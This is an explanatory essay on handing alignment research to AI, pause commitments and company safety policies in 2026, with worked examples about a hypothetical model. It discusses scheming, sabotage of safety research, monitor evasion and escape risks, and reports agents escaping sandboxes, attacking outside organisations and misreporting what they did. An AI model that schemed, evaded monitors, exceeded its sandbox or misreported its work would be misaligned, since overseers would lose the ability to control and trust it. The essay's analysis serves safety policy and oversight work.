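The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

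Their research judgement was much worse. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of changing direction.

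Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so an agent can fail at this work without trying to deceive. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also had their own preferred ways of answering the questions and knew that AI had written the work. But the scores weren't close to acceptance, and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

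For Magma, this means Alex might be able to reduce deception on a given measure long before it can judge whether that measure captures the deception that matters.

### What the companies count

The companies' figures don't separate these kinds of work. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development covers all of that work. Suppose alignment makes up a tenth of it. The total would be 26% if Claude led no alignment research and 29% of everything else, or if it led all the alignment research and 18% of everything else.

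OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Developers do much of their alignment training at that stage, but the time saved doesn't show whether the smaller model became better aligned. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

It would be more useful for companies to report the share of alignment projects that AI leads, and to count projects with an automatic score separately from those that need expert judgement. They could also report how often their experts reject the results.

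### How honest researchers could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing it is scheming. They think the research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be free of scheming. Somebody has to judge what tests of honesty reveal about situations too dangerous to test, and then combine many uncertain results, and people are unreliable at both tasks.

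Human researchers make such mistakes too, but AI could make them harder to notice. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that people see and leave the ones they don't. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might, for example, reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a test file "scheming_test.py". Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

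Agents that share weights and training may repeat one another's errors. Suppose Magma initially thinks Alex's successor is 50% likely to be scheming. Copies of Alex then write ten papers, each of which would halve the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and are worthless if that theory is wrong. If the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability of scheming is about 5%, or 50 times higher, even though every paper may be correct given the theory.

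In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a misaligned model.

The danger grows when agents invent the measures they optimise for. The Superalignment team studied how to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor. It measured success by "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the two models' abilities that the training closes. By 2026 AI agents were optimising for this measure, but people had chosen it and could argue about its faults. If agents choose the next measure, a hidden fault in it could affect all the research that uses it.

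Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI to do alignment research reliably. Developers can train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or they can split a hard judgement into easier ones. Developers who can't judge the harder task will struggle to confirm that the skill has carried over. Splitting still leaves some difficult judgements, and existing methods can't properly recombine answers whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents hide errors in a body of research and measuring how many of the errors reviewers find with AI help.

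An AI that schemes while doing alignment research would be worse still. Among the threats before hand-off, the AI 2040 roadmap ranks AI that secretly shapes its successors' aims first and AI that sabotages safety research second. Anthropic exempts alignment work from its 14-day wait. The exemption lets that work benefit from a new model sooner, but it also assigns work that is especially hard to check to a model that has had little examination.

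### What hand-off requires

People keep control of the research they delegate to AI systems as long as they check it and can reject it. At hand-off, they stop relying on that control. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, describes a hand-off in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rivals' AI, and make the strategic decisions. People would still decide long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

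The systems would need the right abilities and the right motives:

| Requirement | A possible test | How a pass could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does good research on messy, conceptual problems | Give it questions from unpublished work and have experts grade the answers | Aligning its successors may be harder than anything people have solved |
| Makes sound strategic decisions | Give it only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its advice looks good now | Graders may prefer advice that fits what they already believe |
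| Isn't scheming | Stage chances to misbehave, and practise detection on deliberately misaligned models | It may recognise the tests, or scheme in a way the practice models didn't |
| Tries its best when nobody can check | Train it on some kinds of task and test it on others | People can only grade tasks that they can check |
| Accepts correction and builds successors that do too | Let it train a weaker model and examine the result | Its later successors may be too capable to examine in this way |

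Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems need not be perfect, only aligned, wise and competent enough to make each successor more so. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach. Most of the difficulty is in making the first systems good enough. If they are, he guesses that they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

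Even good AI systems would have to put extra effort into alignment, known as the alignment tax. Keeping AI aligned might take almost no effort, or ten times as much as making it more capable. If it took an equal amount, the company would need twice the total effort to keep pace with a rival that ignored alignment. The systems would therefore have to gain time as well as do research, perhaps by helping to negotiate an agreement or by giving rivals alignment methods that take less effort.

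### The lowest capability that suffices

Under the AI 2040 roadmap, the company would by default stop raising its AI's general capability once the AI is capable enough for hand-off. It would then spend most of its remaining lead on making the AI trustworthy and improving any specific skills the AI lacked. This level of capability doesn't make hand-off safe, because a scheming model can reach it too.

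A company that stopped much earlier would get weaker help from its AI, which couldn't yet take over all the work. But going further makes scheming more likely and the AI harder to control and oversee. Going further may also be unnecessary. Greenblatt thinks AI no cleverer than the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. The roadmap allows exceptions, such as stopping sooner if a company has a large lead, or continuing if it has a reliable way to prevent scheming at higher capability.

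Developers will find it hard to tell when AI first becomes good enough to take over alignment research. One of the roadmap's writers gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then. The results from Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to worry about the upper end, because if AI stays much worse at open-ended research than at engineering, it could become extremely capable in general before it can take over alignment research. Developers could train the missing skills directly, but the roadmap acknowledges that this might also speed up AI progress in general.

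The paper predicts that, in practice, companies will go past the minimum, increasing capability too quickly and also delaying any deliberate hand-off for too long because they want to keep people involved. Suppose Magma's reviewers can read 50 research reports a week. They can read everything if Alex writes 40 a week, but if Alex writes 4,000, they can read only one in 80 and have to approve the rest unread. By then Alex is directing the research, although Magma never decided to let it or checked whether it met the requirements.

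### Whether any test could justify the trust

A critic can object that no available test could justify hand-off. Tests of behaviour only work if the AI isn't manipulating them and people can judge its answers. Hand-off is meant for work that people can't judge, and if the AI fails at it there may be no second attempt. Chen and colleagues' methods passed a hidden benchmark, but people wrote it and knew what a good answer looked like.

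*AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario with far more time before hand-off. In the discussion of it, one of its writers accepts part of this objection, agreeing that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The writer also wishes the group had thought about this more carefully.

Two replies address scheming in particular. A comment on Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers an AI that plans to work safely for six months and then betray people when asked to create its successor. The comment suggests that such a thought might be detectable, and that detecting it is at least easier than making alignment survive a huge change in circumstances. Anthropic would rely on its bumpers, but it is confident in them only for agents at about human-expert level, which is another reason to hand off at the lowest capability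 that suffices. But both replies are weaker if models reveal less of their reasoning, as OpenAI reported that Astra does.

The roadmap's stronger reply is that refusing to hand off alignment research may be worse. A company that refuses but keeps making its AI more capable will depend on the AI anyway once people can't follow the work. It would do better to choose when to hand off, test what it can and use the systems it has most reason to trust.

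This is a good argument against drifting, but it doesn't show that hand-off is acceptably safe. The roadmap says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan, and Greenblatt would much prefer more time. The argument also depends on the company continuing to increase capability. Magma could instead hand over only the tasks on which it can test Alex well, and have Alex work no faster than reviewers can read its reports. That would use up Magma's lead faster but keep people in control of the research while they looked for better tests.

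## Deciding in advance what a warning sign will trigger

No matter how carefully Magma tests Alex before giving it research to do, somebody will eventually see Alex do something worrying. Such behavior is a warning sign if it suggests that the model is misaligned or that its safeguards are inadequate. Under the bumpers method, Magma would look for the cause and retrain Alex. It would also have to decide, either in advance or after the sign appears, whether Alex keeps working in the meantime and who has the authority to stop it.

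### The case for deciding early

Warning signs are usually ambiguous. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new internal model that could pursue a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment where a developer runs a model. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Persistence also makes a model more useful, so a manager could honestly see the same behaviour as progress.

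Suppose Magma thinks there is a 5% chance that Alex is trying to escape, and then its monitor raises an alert. The monitor does this 80% of the time if Alex is trying to escape and 10% of the time if it isn't. The alert raises the chance to about 30%, so it is still probably a false alarm.

Whether Magma should pause at 30% depends on how much it would lose by pausing and how much it would lose by ignoring a real escape attempt. Suppose that in a quiet month Magma would lose 1 unit from a week's pause and 20 from ignoring a real attempt. It should then pause whenever the chance of a real attempt is above 5%. A week before a launch, with a rival close behind, Magma might lose 10 units from the same pause, which raises the threshold to 50%. It would now ignore a 30% alert that would have made it pause a month earlier, although Alex is no less dangerous. If outsiders would also lose 180 units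 in an escape, counting their losses brings the launch-week threshold back down to 5%. Managers are more likely to count those losses when they write a rule in advance than when they are deciding whether to delay a launch.

Deadlines seem to have had this effect at OpenAI. Months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives disregarded the warning to meet release deadlines, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, which draws on messages that The New York Times saw.

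The main objection to fixed rules is that they go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. This is a good reason for Magma to leave the choice of test open, but Magma can still settle in advance who judges the result, how long they have, and what happens if they can't agree.

### A commitment with all its parts

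A promise to "pause if the risk becomes unacceptable" contains an action and almost nothing else. To be usable, it also needs an observation, a judge, a time limit and a condition for resuming. Magma might write this one for Alex's training:

| Part | Magma's rule |
|---|---|
| Observation | Alex opens a network connection that its task doesn't allow, or the monitor loses track of Alex for ten minutes |
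| Judge | The safety engineer on call, who doesn't report to the head of training |
| Action | Training stops, engineers save the current copy of Alex, and other runs on the same machines lose their tools |
| Time limit | Training stops automatically after 30 minutes unless the engineer has shown that the alert is false |
| Condition for resuming | Engineers show that the alert was false. Otherwise they reproduce the escape and block it, 3,000 new escape attempts fail, and an outside evaluator checks the results |

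One night an alert arrives at 2:10. By 2:25 the engineer has found that Magma approved the connection last week but nobody updated the list, so training continues. On the Friday before a launch, another alert arrives at 2:10. Nobody can explain it by 2:40, so training stops. By Monday the engineers have found and fixed a badly configured server that Alex used to reach the internet. The head of training wants to restart, but she has to wait for the escape attempts and the outside check, which take until the following Sunday. Magma has lost nine days, or about 15% of a two-month lead.

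If all 3,000 attempts fail, Magma can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. A scheming Alex might fail on purpose, so Magma should have other models make some of the attempts.

False alarms also take up training time. If Magma gets ten alerts a week, and training stops for the eight hours it takes to explain one of them, it loses about 5% of its training time. Magma can plan for that loss in advance, which is harder when managers have to argue for each pause.

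*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI has used since August 2026. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule's best feature is that doubt leads to a pause. But the pause depends on people doing what the company expects, and some of the people judging the alert belong to the research team whose work they would be stopping. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so a fast agent could have about an hour before the activity is paused.

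### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each would need, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

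Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that unconditional commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

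Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps two duties to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
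- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty covers a rival that is close behind and whose precautions are weak or unknown, which is the case most of this planning is for. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It added this in version 3.1, in April, and called it a clarification. Anthropic was already free to pause whenever it wanted, so the sentence gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

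The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. This extra approval is a useful check on the argument that inaction has its own risks, but it applies only when the executives accept that they are relying on that argument.

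Anthropic has also had trouble defining the warning sign. It revised the research threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that a steady or slowing rate of progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, but the estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be above or below two. The policy therefore also needs a rule for what Anthropic does when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

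Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In a comment on the post, he adds that he had always expected such commitments to work through government policy, not voluntary pauses. An earlier critic complained in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic presented it misleadingly. Karnofsky and the critic therefore agree that the original promise was weaker than it sounded. The promise still had some force, because Anthropic had to announce publicly that it was weakening it.

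### OpenAI's thresholds and safety cases

When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in 2023, it set one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The second threshold matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach "Critical", the highest level of risk, in cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a committee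 of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

OpenAI proposed a stricter approach on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a kind of argument that other safety-critical industries have long used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to AI development, including training.

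A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that people can test. Magma might claim that another month of training Alex won't cause serious harm. It could support this with three smaller claims: Alex can't reach the internet, the monitor would notice within 30 minutes if it did, and staff could then stop it before it did much damage. The 3,000 failed escape attempts would be evidence that Alex can't reach the internet. If Alex does reach it, Magma will know which claim was false and can ask whether the other two still justify training.

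If a safety case is compulsory, training also has to wait when nobody is sure whether the model is dangerous. It can continue only once somebody shows that doing so is safe enough, whereas a threshold would allow it to continue until the danger was shown.

Under the guidelines, a colleague who isn't involved in making the main argument writes a report attacking the safety case, and the training team has to answer it, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each has a veto. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. Developers also prepare a plan to pause every affected run if a new flaw invalidates the case.

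Giving each reviewer a veto is much more cautious than taking a majority vote. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting a bad safety case, there is a 78% chance that at least one will veto it, but only a 35% chance that a majority will reject it. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers work for the same company and read much of the same evidence.

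Google DeepMind's rule on alert thresholds, quoted in the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*, specifies who approves the response plan but not what the plan must contain.

| Commitment | Observation | Judge | Action | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A highly capable model, plus evidence about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay development and deployment | Not fixed | A strong safety argument, precautions as good as rivals', or loss of the lead |
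| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI's leadership, with internal oversight | Strengthen safeguards during development and before release | Not fixed | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's alert rule | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity | 30 minutes | Not fixed |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | No adequate safety case, or an unanswered alert | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Don't start or continue the run | A set limit for answering alerts | An adequate safety case |
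| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches an alert threshold | Company councils | Whatever the response plan contains | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Most of these commitments are weakest on timing and on how a pause ends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies set conditions for halting when their safeguards are insufficient. The company itself usually judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

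### What the companies did in 2026

Five decisions from July to September show how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to real warning signs.

| Warning sign | Delay before the company noticed | Action and length | Reason for resuming | Did an earlier rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | About a week | Risky tool use stopped at once, some training paused for two weeks, and the largest run held until 28 August | New security requirements in place | Apparently not |
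| OpenAI's Astra may be Critical (August) | Days | Development and release slowed for under four weeks | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent reaches the internet (September) | Apparently less than a day | Frontier training and internal use paused for 11 days | Flaws found in tests repaired | No known rule |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives users in tests (September) | Before release | Release cancelled | OpenAI plans to retrain, not release this version | No known rule |
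| Claude breaks into three organisations (disclosed in July) | Three months or more for the earliest tests | Outside cyber tests halted and riskier training environments paused for several weeks | Unclear | No |

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI had been monitoring the uses it thought most dangerous, but not every training run and test in which a model used tools.

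Once OpenAI knew, it quickly stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it said its new approach went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, which suggests the framework hadn't required the whole pause.

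The framework did require OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the company said it would do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI acted on this warning sign while it was still uncertain, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

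The repairs OpenAI made in August weren't enough. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Press Trust of India reported that this happened on the same day as the pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot.

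The September pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had sent teams of agents to attack its research systems, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. It repaired the flaws they used, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than finding no route at all, but it is probably the kind of result such a test can produce.

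OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described flaws they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 9 October the company was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI therefore seems to have ended the pause on its own judgement.

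GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. A decline from the previous model is a fairly easy warning sign to agree on, and a company could make it a rule not to release a model that is less honest than the one it replaces.

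Anthropic found its own warning sign in old records. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reports. Anadolu Agency reports that the badly configured tests dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

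Its policy didn't require this, because the two duties to delay depend on what rivals are doing and on a research threshold, and a break-in during a test affects neither. A policy based on a model's capabilities can easily fail to cover warning signs in its behavior. Anthropic later delayed training for six weeks, but by its own account no incident prompted the delay.

### Two readings of the record

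In about ten weeks, OpenAI held back work three times and gave up a release. On a favourable reading, this shows that companies will stop when the evidence is clear. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says the training pause weakened its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its two training pauses totalled 25 days, about two-fifths of a two-month lead, though the real delay was probably shorter because some work continued.

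A sceptic could say that the companies acted after harm, briefly and at their own discretion. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches, has made a similar criticism. He resigned from OpenAI and wrote that it releases systems first and strengthens safeguards when problems appear, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

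The sceptical reading fits the break-ins better. Both companies' models attacked outsiders before the training pauses began, and OpenAI's executives had already received a warning about monitoring. The companies also chose when to resume training.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for the favourable reading, because OpenAI slowed down in response to a warning sign that was still uncertain, as its written rule required. But a cyber threshold is easier to test than misalignment, and OpenAI was under close public scrutiny after July. GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman described the decision to skip its release as part of the "normal course" of business, and a model that misleads its users would have been a poor product anyway. thezvi welcomed the decision but noted that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI could skip a release without losing much.

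Outsiders can't use the known cases to choose confidently between the readings, because they mostly hear about warning signs that led to a pause or a scandal. A company that ignored ten ambiguous alerts and paused for the eleventh would look careful to them. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

A complete record of serious alerts would help most in showing whether companies pause work because of the evidence. Companies could let independent evaluators see every alert, with its date, the judge's decision and the time until work stopped. If the evidence drives the decisions, equally serious alerts should lead to pauses about equally often, whether or not a launch is near. Suppose an evaluator grades 40 alerts as equally serious without knowing their dates. If the company paused for 12 of the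 20 that came in ordinary weeks but for only 4 of the 20 that came shortly before a launch, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

The September guidelines should produce other evidence. Evaluators could check whether any senior reviewer has used a veto, whether a report attacking a safety case has ever changed a training run, and whether the company wrote its conditions for resuming before the pause or during it. The strongest evidence would be if the company paused a profitable model for a long time over an ambiguous sign, before anyone outside had been harmed and while a rival was about to release its own model. If the company also waited for an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before restarting, the sceptical reading would be hard to defend.

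## Slowing down: when, for how long and with whom

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed a break-in or a bad test result. A developer can also slow down before anything has gone wrong, to give safety work time to catch up with capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this "pacing" and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares using them to study alignment with using bacteria to study human psychology. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, he worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of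 hijacked computers.

He believes even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more reliably, align models better, learn to interpret what happens inside them and test them for longer. Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. A company's lead over its competitors determines how much of that time it can gain alone.

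### How large the leads are

In November, Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These are one executive's rough estimates, and he gave them to explain why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice. He had some reason to choose low figures, because the delay sounds larger when leads are short.

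The usual way to measure a lead is to compare dates. If Magma's model first scored 60 on a benchmark in March and a rival's model first did so in June, the rival was three months behind.

This comparison can mislead a planner because it normally covers only released models. If Magma holds its models back for three months before release and the rival holds its own back for one, Magma's real lead is five months. The comparison also depends on the benchmark, since a company can lead in coding while trailing in research. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, which it released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents, but that ranking doesn't show whether Google leads in research.

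The comparison also measures how far behind the rival was, while Magma needs to know how long the rival will now take to cover the same distance. If the rival's progress speeds up 1.9-fold, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it will make three months of progress at its old pace in about seven weeks.

Amodei's two figures don't separate closed models from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The same comparison of dates would also measure the lead over open models, which matters if the closed developers all pause together. Suppose Magma's nearest closed rival is three months behind and the best open model is nine months behind. Magma can stay ahead for three months if it stops alone. If all the closed developers stopped, they could keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for about nine months, or longer if the open developers stopped too. Once an open model with that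 capability was released, nobody could recall it, and its users could remove its safeguards.

### Plans for different amounts of time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible responses by how much political support they have, because support determines how much time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who supports slowing down | Time or resources for safety | What they would do with it |
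|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and raise capability slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand off quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power | Get research out of AI systems and prepare a hand-off that is plausibly safe |
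| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to win more support |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, which involves ten years of cooperation. Few people would accept even the lower risk from any other technology.

Greenblatt recommends that people worried about takeover concentrate on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, rather than on Plan A. A plan's value depends on how likely people are to be in a position to use it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the world has a 5% chance of following Plan A, research that cuts the risk there from 7% to 5% would reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the world has a 40% chance of following Plan D, research that cuts the risk there from 50% to 45% would reduce the total risk by 2 percentage points.

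Political work can still be as valuable as research. By Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A reduces the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants corresponds to Plan B, so no company can provide it alone. A company alone can reach Plan C at best, and it isn't obvious that any had reached even that during most of 2026.

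### Why a company might slow down late

The AI 2040 roadmap works out Plan C for a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company would save most of its lead until its AI was capable enough for hand-off, then use that time to make the AI trustworthy. It should keep a little of the lead for after the hand-off, when the AI systems will also need time to work safely.

The roadmap's main argument for slowing late is that stronger AI does more safety research in each month of the pause. Researchers can also study the faults of a stronger model directly. This assumes that the company can contain its AI well enough until the pause that most of the danger would come from going further.

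Suppose a rival will reach a dangerous level of capability in six months, whatever Magma does. Alex already makes safety research three times as fast. If Magma stops raising capability now, the six months will yield 18 months' worth of research. If Magma first spends a month making Alex stronger, and the stronger Alex makes research ten times as fast, the remaining five months will yield 50 months' worth.

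The need for people to check the research could remove nearly all of this advantage. If Magma's staff can check at most four months' worth of research in a month, the later stop yields only 20 months' worth. If they can check at most 3.6 months' worth, it yields 18, the same as stopping now.

Checking might slow the weaker Alex as well. Suppose people have to do a fifth of every project at their own speed. A threefold speed-up of the rest then makes the whole project 2.1 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up makes it 3.6 times as fast. The early stop yields about 13 months' worth of research and the late one about 18, so the late stop keeps some of its advantage. Magma would need to find out which kind of bottleneck it has before choosing.

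Magma also runs a risk during the extra month, because a stronger Alex might escape or sabotage the research. Suppose the hand-off has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe with no further research, and that every 24 months' worth of research halves this chance. It would be about 18% after the early stop, 7% after a late stop that yields 50 months' worth of research and 17% after one that yields 20. With 50 months' worth, stopping late is safer if the extra month carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. With 20, the yield when checking caps the speed-up at fourfold, that threshold falls to about 1%, so even a modest limit on checking can make a strong case for stopping late very weak.

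A large lead lets a company pause earlier, and the roadmap allows for three other exceptions:

- A company should stop sooner if it would lose the ability to control its AI before the AI is ready for hand-off, although the roadmap would accept some of this risk to have more time later.
- If security is so bad that a rival's progress comes mostly from stolen models and methods, slowing early costs almost nothing, because the thief slows down too.
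- A company can go further before stopping if the AI's ability, not human understanding, is what limits safety research, and the company can still control a stronger AI.

The roadmap recommends this plan, even though it warns that takeover may still be the most likely outcome, because it assumes rivals would otherwise create an even larger risk. It also assumes that leaders will accept delays with serious drawbacks to reduce the risk of takeover.

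That last assumption matters a great deal for a company that wants to slow down late. The argument for waiting another month before slowing down will seem about as good next month, when Alex is even stronger. If Magma doesn't decide in advance when to stop, it could keep putting off the slowdown until a rival has caught up.

### What six weeks is worth

Anthropic has now given up some of its lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

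Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. So if Anthropic really loses six weeks, it is fair for Amodei to call the delay substantial.

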